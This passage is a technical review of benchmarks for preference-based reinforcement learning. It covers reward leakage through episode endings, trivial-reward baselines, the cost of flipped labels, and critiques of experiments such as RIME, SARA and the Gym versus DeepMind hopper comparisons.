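Whether the reward should be 0 after an episode would normally end depends on the task. Zero works in Mountain Car, where the car gets -1 per step before the summit and 0 afterwards, so arriving early is still best and a segment spent at the top earns more than one spent on the slope. It also works in CartPole, where the agent earns +1 per step until the pole falls and 0 from then on. It would go wrong in a task that gives a penalty at every step and ends on failure, because an agent could crash immediately and collect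 zeros while a careful agent kept receiving penalties. In such a task, the experimenter has to set a lower value.

A fixed episode length is also not enough by itself. If CartPole kept giving +1 per step after the pole fell, every agent would score 500, and all segments would still tie. A reader who finds "fixed-length episodes" in a methods section should also check what reward the agent gets after it fails.

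The repair also makes many labels useless early in training. Suppose episodes last 500 steps, an untrained agent drops the pole after 20, and the program picks 50-step segments at random. Only the first 20 of the 451 possible starting points produce a segment with any reward. In about 91% of pairs, both segments contain no reward, so only about 90 of every 1,000 comparisons provide any information about balancing.

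Observations can leak information about the reward even when episode length does not. According to the description of seals reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, its Atari games have constant-length episodes, but most still include the score in what the agent observes. A reward model could learn to rely on the displayed score instead of evaluating the play.

These faults do not undermine all the earlier results. Páez Franco gave every episode 3,500 steps, so early endings cannot explain why the pendulum agent tolerated 25% reversals. The walking tasks in *B-Pref* also end only at a time limit. An early ending can be harmless when it reveals only a small part of the task. The maintainers of imitation give the example of a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episodes stop if it falls over. A robot that has learned only to stay upright is still far from solving the cube. The maintainers would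 accept such a task if the experimenter disclosed the leak prominently.

### Trivial rewards on recorded data

Researchers can also test for the problem directly by training an agent on a trivial reward and seeing how well it does. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored recordings without acting in the environment. They had a method for learning rewards from comparisons of recorded segments and wanted benchmarks on which a good reward would matter.

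The experiment used 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, and replaced all the rewards in each with zero or with the dataset's average reward. The table gives the scores, averaged over three runs, of agents trained with one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression. In the dataset names, "random" means that an untrained agent made the recordings, "medium" that a moderately good agent made them, "expert" that a good one did, and "replay" that they came from a mixture of policies. The "acting at random" column gives the score of an agent that learns nothing.

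| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Acting at random | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maze, U-shaped** | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| **Maze, medium-sized** | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| **Traffic, merging, random** | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| **Kitchen robot, complete** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25.0% |
| **Half-cheetah, random** | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
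| Kitchen robot, mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.7% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 | 11.4% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 3,830.2 | −285.8 | 4.6% |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 18.3 | 1.2% |
| Traffic, ring road, random | −42.5 | −42.9 | −44.3 | −166.2 | 0.3% |
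| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Kitchen robot, partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0% |

The last column, which sets the order of the rows, compares the true reward with the best and worst alternatives. If G is the score with the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the other three scores, then

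loss = max(G − best, 0) / (G − worst) × 100%

For the U-shaped maze, this is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or about 87%. Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20% and kept the five datasets in bold. On six of the 17 datasets, the agent did better with the average reward everywhere than with the true reward.

Consider what this does to a robustness claim. On half-cheetah-medium, a constant reward earns 3,984 against 4,096 for the true reward, a normalised return of 0.97. A method that scored 0.97 there with 40% of its labels wrong would have done no better than a method with no labels. (A trivial reward can for this reason serve as the zero point of a robustness score.)

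Shin and colleagues explain the result from the learning algorithm. It raises the probability of each recorded action in proportion to a weight

w = exp[(R − V) / τ]

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V is the return the algorithm expects from that state, and τ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, R and V are zero and every weight is 1. The agent then simply copies the recordings. Copying is a good strategy when the recordings all come from an expert. It is a poor one in the mazes, where a ball rolls to one random place after another and only the reward identifies which place matters. Random behaviour and recordings made for many different tasks therefore give the reward real work to do.

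A positive constant reward brings back the CartPole leak, because longer recordings have a larger R and the agent copies them more. Episodes of the hopper, a one-legged robot, end when it falls, and using the average reward scores higher than zero reward on all five of its datasets (130 versus 29 on the random dataset). The half-cheetah's episodes all have the same length, and the two rewards give similar scores on four of its five datasets.

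Some rows deserve less trust. With the true reward, half-cheetah agents scored 468 when trained on expert recordings and 4,096 when trained on mediocre ones, so the algorithm was evidently failing on the expert data for some reason other than the reward. It doesn't show much that a constant reward did as well there. The kitchen scores are rounded too coarsely to check the percentages, and the 16.7% for the mixed dataset cannot follow from its printed scores, since the average reward did better than the true one. Half-cheetah-random passed exactly at the threshold, with an agent that hardly learned to run. The two mazes are the most convincing cases.

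The same group's next experiment shows why the choice of environment matters. They compared five methods of picking pairs to label, using error-free simulated labels and scores scaled so that 100 matches the true reward. The method made little difference on hopper-medium, where scores ranged from 89 to 94, but a large difference on the medium-sized maze, where they ranged from 44 to 86. Six volunteers also labelled pairs for that maze. With their labels, the best method scored 122.6 on the table's scale, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and at most 34.5 for a trivial reward, so the result clearly depended on the labels.

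### Why a wrong reward can still work

Copying the recorded behavior does not fully explain why agents can do well without the true reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on D4RL and on recordings of a robot arm, using five algorithms. They tried zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards did clearly better than agents that copied the recordings, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward. Hopper agents fell less often, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged them to stay up.

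Their explanation has two parts:

1. Offline algorithms are pessimistic. They cannot try out an action that is missing from the recordings, so they assume that it ends badly. The agent therefore prefers behaviour that keeps it in familiar situations for a long time, which Li, Misra and colleagues call a survival instinct.
2. Recordings are often biased in a helpful direction. If data collection stops whenever the robot falls, the recordings contain little of what happens after a fall. An agent that stays in familiar situations then has to stay on its feet.

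One example is a grid that contains a key and some lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent solved the task with any of three wrong rewards, while an agent that copied the recordings failed.

They also propose a measure of the bias. If J* is the best achievable return and J_min is the lowest true return among the agents trained on the three wrong rewards, the estimated bias is J* / (J* − J_min). With J* = 100 and J_min = 80, it is 5. It becomes infinite when even the worst of the three reaches the best return, as happened on the expert recordings of the hopper and a two-legged walker.

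The experiments mostly fit the explanation. Agents trained with wrong rewards did well on hopper and walker data in which longer recordings had higher returns. On most half-cheetah data, where every recording has the same length, they did no better than agents that copied the recordings. On replay data for the hopper and walker, which show many different ways to stay in situations the data covers, agents trained with the true reward usually did better. Li, Misra and colleagues conclude that more varied data can make an agent more sensitive to a bad reward, although researchers usually regard variety as an advantage.

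That last result disagrees with the table, in which a constant reward beat the true one on hopper-medium-replay. The two groups used different algorithms and slightly different wrong rewards. The algorithm matters a lot, since one of the five, conservative Q-learning, failed almost completely on the walker data when the rewards were wrong. Whether a task needs feedback therefore depends on the recordings and the learning algorithm as well as the environment, and an experimenter should run the test with the algorithm the experiment will use.

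A task can be difficult without needing the feedback. The maze needed the reward, although its state is only four numbers. The robot-arm tasks are much harder to control, yet two of the five algorithms, given wrong rewards, generally succeeded at them about as often as copying did, or more often. The recordings ended on success and otherwise ran to a limit of 500 steps, so their endings again revealed the goal.

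The survival instinct is a property of agents that learn from recordings. An agent that learns by acting in the environment explores beyond a fixed dataset, and Li, Misra and colleagues stress that such agents are much more sensitive to a wrong reward. Their result is therefore more relevant to experiments like those of Yuan and colleagues, who trained on stored recordings, than to *B-Pref*. The crowd's average score of 73 on walking and running bodies would be easier to interpret alongside the score of an agent trained on the same recordings with a zero reward.

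Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of the benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026. The usual way of simulating labels has not changed. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for carrying preferences over to new tasks, uses a teacher that compares total true reward, and describes this as standard practice. Such a teacher works well where the reward varies from step to step, but its comparisons end in ties wherever the reward is constant.

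### Use in debugging

A task that fails the test can still help with debugging. The maintainers of the imitation library allow variable-length episodes for checking that a program runs and for studying the leak itself. CartPole runs quickly, so a crash or a mismatch between two parts of the program shows up in minutes.

An agent can learn to balance the pole even when the feedback code is wrong. On standard CartPole, a program that accidentally swapped the labels, so that the worse segment always won, would still pass because the compared segments tie and swapping the labels of a tie changes nothing. The programmer therefore needs a second run that ought to fail, such as Makarov's with an untrained reward network. Freire and colleagues' paired tasks provide this check for a program that merely favours long episodes.

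A tiny debugging task can also need feedback. In Freire and colleagues' InitShift, an expert starts at the root of a small tree and always turns right, towards a leaf worth +2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where turning left earns +1 and turning right earns −1. The demonstrations contain no information about those two leaves, and several imitation methods did worse than random because they had learned that turning right is good. The preference method succeeded because the teacher could compare the two leaves directly. With a constant reward, the agent would have no reason to prefer either leaf, and with reversed labels it would go to the wrong one.

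CartPole becomes a useful test when the goal is changed. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes in a version that always runs for 200 steps, so the pole can swing all the way round. They used these recordings and preference comparisons to train agents for three goals. One agent kept the pole up for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another spun it clockwise for 128 steps, up from 71, and a third spun it anticlockwise for 190, up from 72. All three learned from the same recordings in the same environment, so only the preferences can explain why one agent spun the pole clockwise and another anticlockwise.

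## Whether tolerance of wrong labels survives in harder tasks

A task can depend on feedback but need very little of it. If an experimenter supplies far more labels than a small task requires, the extra labels can compensate for errors that would prevent learning in a harder task. The number of extra labels needed depends on the flip rate.

### What random reversals cost

Suppose a teacher would prefer segment A with probability p, and a program then reverses the answer with probability ε. The recorded label favours A if the teacher chose A and the program left the answer alone, or if the teacher chose B and the program reversed it:

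P(label favours A) = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A preference of 0.90 becomes 0.70 at ε = 25% and 0.58 at 40%. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on language models, proves that the best-fitting model under a common training loss reproduces this shifted probability. When ε is below 50%, A is still preferred, but the gap between its probability and 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2ε.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. If n labels compare a nearly even pair, the share favouring A varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. With an error rate of ε, the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so n labels with errors are about as informative as n(1 − 2ε)² labels without errors.

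| Flip rate | A preference of 0.90 becomes | Labels needed, relative to none reversed | What 500 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1 | 500 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 | 320 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 4 | 125 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3 | 80 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | No number is enough | 0 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 4, for the opposite goal | 125, for the opposite goal |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1, for the opposite goal | 500, for the opposite goal |

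The rule is too lenient for pairs with a clear winner. A single label on the pair in the table is right 90% of the time. To match that accuracy when 25% of labels are reversed, an experimenter would need to take the majority of nine labels. When 40% are reversed, it would take the majority of more than 60.

Suppose an agent can learn an easy task from 100 error-free labels and a hard one from 300, and an experimenter collects 500 labels for each. Without errors, the agent learns both tasks. With 25% of the labels reversed, each set is worth only 125 error-free labels, so the agent learns the easy task but not the hard one. At 40%, it learns neither. The experimenter might report that the method tolerates 25% errors only in easy tasks, but with 1,200 labels the agent would have learned the hard task too. Tolerance in this example depends on both the task and the number of labels.

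Correcting the loss for a known flip rate does not avoid the cost. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which trains language models on comparisons, assumes that the learner knows ε, and in practice tunes it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for this method:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

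This equals the loss on the original labels when averaged over the reversals. But at ε = 25% it gives the loss on the given label a weight of 1.5 and the loss on the reversed label a weight of −0.5, and at 40% the weights are 3 and −2. Recording A instead of B therefore changes the loss by two or five times as much as usual, so chance has more influence, and averaging it out takes 4 or 25 times as many labels. At 50% the denominator is zero, so the corrected loss is undefined.

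When more than 50% of the labels are wrong, they become informative again, but about the wrong goal. At 100%, they are as consistent as error-free labels, and an agent that learns well from them should do as badly as possible on the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports rates above 50% in human labels, which contradicted the built-in reward 60% and 55% of the time for two sets of robot-hand recordings.

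### Three tasks in one thesis

Páez Franco's thesis directly tests whether tolerance falls as tasks get harder. It compares six flip rates (0, 25, 40, 50, 75 and 100%) in Pendulum, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, with two ways of picking pairs and three training runs for each combination. The table shows the results at 25%, along with settings from the thesis's appendix.

| | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
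|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Their worth at 25% reversals | 125 | 125 | 175 |
| Teacher's temperature | 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Discount per step | None | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Training steps for the agent | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 25% reversals, active selection | No significant difference (p = 0.476) | Worse (p = 0.0001) | Worse (p = 0.0001) |
| 25% reversals, random selection | Worse (p = 0.0001) | Worse (p = 0.0001) | Worse (p = 0.0001) |

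Under active selection, the results at both 25% and 40% reversals resemble the invented example. Páez Franco concludes that the environment's complexity strongly affects the decline. That may be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the p-values suggest.

One problem is that the test must have treated the last 20 evaluation episodes as separate observations to get a p-value of 0.0001. With three runs on each side, there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two equal groups, so a two-sided permutation test on whole runs cannot give a p-value below 0.1. But the episodes come from the same few trained agents, and if one agent had a bad reward model, that would worsen the results of all its episodes. The p-values are good evidence that these particular agents differed, but much weaker evidence that another three runs would differ in the same way, which is what a claim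 about robustness requires.

The comparison between tasks is even weaker. A significant result in Lunar Lander and a non-significant one in Pendulum do not establish that the two tasks differ, because the harm could be similar in size but harder to detect in Pendulum. The thesis contains no test of the difference in harm, and the two tasks' returns are in different units. The p-values cannot be used to rank the harm either, because 29 of the 30 comparisons with the error-free agent gave exactly 0.0001. Under random selection, Pendulum was no more tolerant than the other tasks, so the whole contrast depends on one cell of the table.

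Pendulum's error-free agents also had limited room to get worse. The task's main penalty at each step is the squared angle from upright, in radians. An agent that let the pendulum hang still for a whole 3,500-step episode would earn about −34,500, while one that swung it up and held it upright would lose very little after the first few seconds. The error-free agents averaged about −11,500 under active selection, so they were far from balancing the pendulum throughout. Páez Franco describes performance across the tasks as satisfactory and slightly below that from training on the true reward. Even so, an agent that has only partly learned a task is a poor baseline for showing that errors do no harm.

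Other settings changed along with the difficulty. The temperature is the inverse of *B-Pref*'s constant β, so a higher temperature makes the teacher less reliable. When the segments differ by 1 point of true reward, the teacher errs about 1% of the time at Pendulum's temperature and about 36% at those of the other two tasks, before any labels are deliberately reversed. How many extra errors this caused depends on the size of the rewards in each task. The discount also differed. In Lunar Lander's 97-step segments, the first 20 steps carried about 65% of the weight, while in Pendulum every step counted equally. An experimenter who tunes each task separately, as Páez Franco did, gets better agents but can no longer attribute a difference between tasks to difficulty alone.

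The two highest flip rates should not be read as more severe conflict, as they are in the thesis. Reversing 75% of the labels leaves as much information as reversing 25%, but that information favours the opposite goal. In Bipedal Walker, agents at 75% reversals did better on the true reward under random selection than under active selection. Páez Franco takes this as a sign that random selection copes better with disagreement, but it may only mean that random selection learned the opposite goal less well.

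Páez Franco acknowledges the lack of harder environments and names two families that other researchers commonly use, Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot bodies. Both would have been more realistic, but they need many more training steps than the available hardware and time allowed. Technical problems ruled out the university's supercomputer, which left one machine with a single graphics card. Three tasks, six flip rates, two selection methods and three seeds make 108 runs of four to five hours each, or roughly 18 to 22 days of continuous computing if they ran one after another. These limits are a good reason for leaving out a robot body, but they have no bearing on whether Pendulum can represent one.

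### Different teachers in walking and manipulation

The *B-Pref* benchmark covers harder tasks. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method both struggled on these tasks with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. By the arithmetic above, the mistaken teacher's 10% error rate should reduce the labels' value by about a third, which would matter little in a task with more labels than needed.

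Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. It helped only marginally with the mistaken teacher and 500 comparisons on Walker. This is expected, because smoothing treats right and wrong labels alike. It keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident but cannot restore the information lost to wrong labels.

The results by teacher do not form a simple scale from easy tasks to hard ones. Lee and colleagues report them in charts and prose, but Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with four of the same teachers and published numerical scores. They kept Walker, Quadruped and Button Press, and added Hammer, in which a robot arm drives a screw into a wall. The walking scores are returns, and the manipulation scores are success rates, each averaged over five runs.

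| Task | Oracle | Tie-calling | Skipping | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

The oracle column shows that Quadruped is harder than Walker, and Hammer harder than Button Press, at least for PEBBLE. Yet the myopic teacher lowered the return by 13% on Walker and left it unchanged on Quadruped. This teacher's errors are systematic, so the arithmetic for random reversals does not apply. The errors matter only when the end of a segment is misleading about the whole segment, which need not happen more often in a harder task.

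The tie-calling and skipping teachers helped most on the two harder tasks, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues saw on Quadruped. The evidence on Hammer is weak because individual runs varied by 35 to 45 percentage points around the average. Another method in the same experiment did worse on Hammer with these teachers than with the oracle, succeeding 67% of the time with the oracle, 44% with the tie-calling teacher and 52% with the skipping one.

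### RIME and the label budget

RIME, Cheng and colleagues' method for filtering out suspect labels, relies on a known habit of neural networks, which tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label that contradicts the pattern so far will therefore have a high loss. RIME adds three steps to PEBBLE:

1. It discards labels whose loss exceeds a moving threshold. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, a reversed label must have a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), or about −ln ρ + ρ/2. For ρ = 0.1, a correct label's loss is at most 0.1 and a reversed one's at least 2.35, so the two are easy to tell apart. The program takes ρ from the labels it trusted at the last update and adds a margin that shrinks as training proceeds, because new behaviour can make a correct label look surprising.
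2. It reverses labels whose loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the reward model gives them a probability below one in a thousand.
3. It begins with a reward model that has already learned to score unfamiliar states highly, so that the filter does not have to start from random scores.

The main comparison covers six tasks at five error rates from 10% to 30%, and RIME beat the other preference methods on nearly all of them. But Cheng and colleagues gave every method more labels as the error rate increased. Hammer received 20,000 labels at 10% errors and 80,000 at 30%. By the rule above, both are equivalent to 12,800 error-free labels, so the extra labels exactly offset the added errors. A reader who sees only success rates by error rate could mistake the effect of the extra labels for tolerance of wrong ones.

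A second experiment held the budget fixed, with five runs per condition:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE at 10%, 20%, 30% errors | RIME at 10%, 20%, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 749, 490, 230 | 909, 806, 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 292, 171, 125 | 484, 400, 117 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 93%, 22%, 18% | 100%, 92%, 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37%, 20%, 16% | 47%, 41%, 2% |

As expected, RIME lost more performance on the harder tasks, Quadruped and Hammer, when the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 30%. Its return fell by 46% on Walker and 76% on Quadruped, and its success rate fell by 61% on Button Press and 96% on Hammer. PEBBLE showed the opposite pattern, with return falling by 69% on Walker and 57% on Quadruped, and success rate falling by 81% on Button Press and 57% on Hammer.

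PEBBLE looks like an exception partly because the comparison uses raw returns, which include what an agent earns on the walking tasks even when its labels are worthless. Cheng and colleagues measured this baseline on Walker, where RIME with half of the labels reversed earned 145 from 5,000 labels and 217 from 10,000. PEBBLE's 230 at 30% errors is barely above the higher figure. On Quadruped, two different methods earned 117 and 125, which suggests a similar baseline. Once these baselines are subtracted, PEBBLE lost nearly all of its advantage on both tasks, while RIME kept over a third of its advantage on Walker and almost none on Quadruped.

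That leaves the manipulation tasks, where a success rate has a natural zero. PEBBLE's success rate fell less on Hammer than on Button Press, but it had less room to fall, since it was only 37% on Hammer at 10% errors. It also varied by about 41 percentage points between runs on Hammer, so five runs are too few to tell which task tolerates wrong labels better. Hammer had twice as many labels as Button Press, and Quadruped had four times as many as Walker. The extra labels may have hidden some of the harm in the harder task of each pair.

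Cheng and colleagues also doubled the label budgets, which allows a check on the rule. It predicts that twice the labels at 20% errors should be worth slightly more than the original number at 10%. RIME performed similarly in the two conditions, with 894 against 909 on Walker, 477 against 484 on Quadruped, and 93% against 100% on Button Press. PEBBLE did worse with twice the labels at 20% errors, with 656 against 749 on Walker, 212 against 292 on Quadruped, and 26% against 93% on Button Press. PEBBLE has no filter, so its reward model can memorise wrong labels. A poor reward model then trains a poor agent, whose behaviour supplies the next pairs. The rule seems to describe the least harm that reversed labels can do, and a method may suffer considerably more.

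RIME also does worse than the rule predicts when errors are common. On Walker with 40% errors, 10,000 labels should be equivalent to 400 correct ones. That is more than the equivalent of 320 that gave a return of 909 at 10% errors, but the return was only 555. With 1,000 labels it was 498, so ten times as many labels raised the return by only 57. The filter probably fails because the reward model that judges the labels has learned from labels that are nearly half wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that it fails at 45% errors on Walker and 40% on Cheetah, a running task.

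The RIME experiment with people adds to the doubts the drone annotator raised about flip rates. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row. If the errors had been random, each student's 100 labels would have been about as informative as four correct ones. Either the students' mistakes fell mostly on pairs where they did little harm, or the written reward was a poor standard for judging the labels.

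### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments often vary task difficulty and the number of labels together. Li and colleagues injected errors at rates from 10% to 40% on Walker, Half-Cheetah and Quadruped, following RIME's set-up. They gave Quadruped 4,000 comparisons and the other two 1,000 because Quadruped is more challenging. This suits their aim of comparing kinds of error within a task, but their results cannot show how much harder Quadruped would be to teach with bad labels if every task had the same number of comparisons.

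*TREND* (2025) supplements labels with a few expert demonstrations. It trains a robot arm on Meta-World tasks using labels from a vision-language model, a program that judges images and text, and up to 40% of those labels are wrong. On one task, opening a drawer, the method's success rate improved by over 40%. The demonstrations contain information about the task that the labels would otherwise have to supply, so the arm may need fewer good labels. An experimenter could report this as tolerance of wrong labels, but it would not carry over to a task that nobody can demonstrate.

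In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, agents learned four Quadruped tasks from recordings, and the researchers repeated the training with higher rates of wrong labels. Every preference method got worse as the rate approached 50%, and the new method's lead over an older one shrank. Both effects are expected, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The published curve averages the four tasks, so it doesn't show whether the harder ones failed at lower error rates.

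*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports the clearest apparent exception. It proposes SARA, a method that learns what the preferred segments have in common instead of fitting each comparison. The researchers tested SARA on recordings against two older methods, Preference Transformer and DPPO. They took existing sets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs, reversed up to 40% of the labels that were not ties, and used eight training runs per condition. The table shows how much scores changed between no added reversals and 40%.

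| Recordings | Numbers in state and action | Preference Transformer | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 14 | −21% | −53% | −22% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 14 | −41% | −49% | +4% |
| Walker, medium-replay | 23 | −17% | −41% | −13% |
| Walker, medium-expert | 23 | −15% | 0% | +1% |
| Kitchen robot, partial | 69 | −14% | −9% | −16% |
| Kitchen robot, mixed | 69 | −7% | +13% | −15% |

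The kitchen robot has by far the most state and action dimensions, and both older methods' scores fell less there than on the hopper. If the number of dimensions measures difficulty, wrong labels did less harm in harder tasks. But the individual scores are noisy. Preference Transformer scored 74, 86, 50 and 59 on the first hopper dataset with 0, 10, 20 and 40% added errors, and separate runs typically differed by around 20 points. The labels may also have contained mistakes from the start. If 20% were already wrong, reversing 40% at random would bring the total to 44%.

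A more serious doubt is whether the kitchen tasks needed the labels. The researchers measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true one across the recordings. For Preference Transformer on the mixed kitchen data, the correlation was 0.01 with no added errors and −0.24 with 40% of labels reversed. The resulting agents scored 53 and 50, respectively, compared with 54 for an agent trained on the true reward. Since an agent could score almost as well with a reward unrelated to the true one, reversing labels could do little to lower its score.

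Some of the easier tasks have the same fault. On the walker's medium-expert recordings, Preference Transformer's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.50 to −0.14, while its score fell by only 15%. On the walker's medium-replay recordings, the true reward scored 78. Preference Transformer scored 74 with a correlation of 0.34 without added errors, and 62 with a correlation of 0.04 with 40% errors. Even there, most of the score remained when the correlation was close to zero.

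## Whether similar tasks rank methods the same way

A small task can still guide the choice between two methods if the method that does better on it also does better on a hard task. Voelcker and colleagues tested this with two simulated robots that look alike and have the same goal, a case where the rankings ought to match.

### Two hopping robots

Gym, the OpenAI library that Gymnasium later replaced, and the DeepMind Control Suite both contain a one-legged hopper that should hop forward without falling over, and both use MuJoCo for the physics. The two hoppers differ in three main ways:

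| | Gym hopper | DeepMind hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4, because the torso has an extra link |
| Reward per step | A bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, less a small cost for large torques | Between 0 and 1 |
| Episode ends | When the robot topples, or at the time limit | After 1,000 steps only |

The ending rule also affects how often the agent receives a reward. When a Gym hopper falls, it starts again on its foot, whereas a DeepMind hopper stays down and earns 0 until it gets up or the 1,000 steps run out. A clumsy agent in the DeepMind version therefore collects a lot of experience with no reward.

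Voelcker and colleagues compared three algorithms that learn from the built-in reward:

- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns directly from what the agent has experienced. PEBBLE uses it to train its agents.
- MBPO (model-based policy optimization) adds a learned model of the environment to SAC. The model predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the agent trains mostly on these predictions.
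- ALM (aligned latent models) also learns a model, but one that predicts a compressed description of the state.

They added a third variant, the Gym hopper without early termination, to test whether early termination caused any difference. Each curve averages 30 training runs, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the results.

| | Gym | Gym without early termination | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
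| SAC | Learns to hop | About the same | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | Earns nothing |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | About the same | Earns nothing |

A researcher would recommend a learned model after testing only on the Gym hopper, but advise against one after testing only on the DeepMind hopper. The difference in early termination explains part of MBPO's poor results, since removing early termination hurt MBPO on an otherwise unchanged robot. It does not explain ALM's poor results, because ALM coped without early termination in Gym and still earned no reward on the DeepMind hopper.

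The settings for each algorithm came from its original paper or a standard implementation and stayed the same in all three variants. Moderate tuning did not make MBPO or ALM perform well. However, the developers of all the algorithms had originally tested them on Gym, so the study may partly measure how well methods do outside the suite they were developed on. TD-MPC2, another algorithm that learns a model, does well on the DeepMind hopper, but Voelcker and colleagues left it out because adapting it to early termination could have required substantial changes. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether learned models help in general, but good evidence that a method's success on one version of the hopper may not carry over to another.

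### Skills that became poses

The fourth algorithm in the study, DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), uses no task reward. The agent practises a set of numbered skills while a second network, the discriminator, predicts which skill it is performing from the states it visits. The agent receives more reward when the prediction is right, so it learns skills that are easy to tell apart. In the original paper, which used the Gym hopper with early termination, the robot learned a variety of dynamic movements, which the paper presented as something the method discovers by itself.

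Voelcker and colleagues show eight of the 20 skills from one DIAYN run on the DeepMind hopper. The robot nearly always moved into a fixed position within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there. The positions were mostly distinct, so they met the algorithm's objective of learning skills that can be told apart. If falling does not end the episode, the robot can easily meet this objective by lying on the ground in a different position for each skill.

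In Gym a fall does end the episode, which rules out most such poses. The dynamic movement credited to DIAYN therefore seems to have come partly from the ending rule, much as a CartPole agent can learn to balance from the ending rule alone. The evidence is weaker than for the other algorithms, because it is a visual judgement, it compares a new implementation with an older paper's videos, and the robot's body changed along with the ending rule. Running DIAYN on the Gym hopper without early termination would have separated the effect of the ending rule from that of the body.

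### Whether the hoppers are simply different tasks

Voelcker and colleagues accept that a robot with an extra joint, a different reward and a different ending rule is a different task, which one could take as a reason not to expect the same ranking of methods. But they argue that if a method cannot cope with one more joint in the torso, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on the wider class of problems that a hopper represents.

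That reply depends on how unusual the hopper is. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six runs each. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. It generally did worse than SAC in the DeepMind suite, and on several tasks there it never improved on an untrained agent. They found the same gap between the suites when they compared ALM with a version of itself that trains only on real experience. On the humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, both methods succeeded in Gym and failed completely in the DeepMind suite.

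Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two of the failing tasks, and none made MBPO work. They also replaced its learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was correct. MBPO then improved on some tasks where it had failed, but in four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. The rule for ending episodes early could not fully explain the gap either, because MBPO did fairly well on the DeepMind walker, which has no such rule. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then called the gap fundamental.

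They changed their minds within a year. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to two details of MBPO's model:

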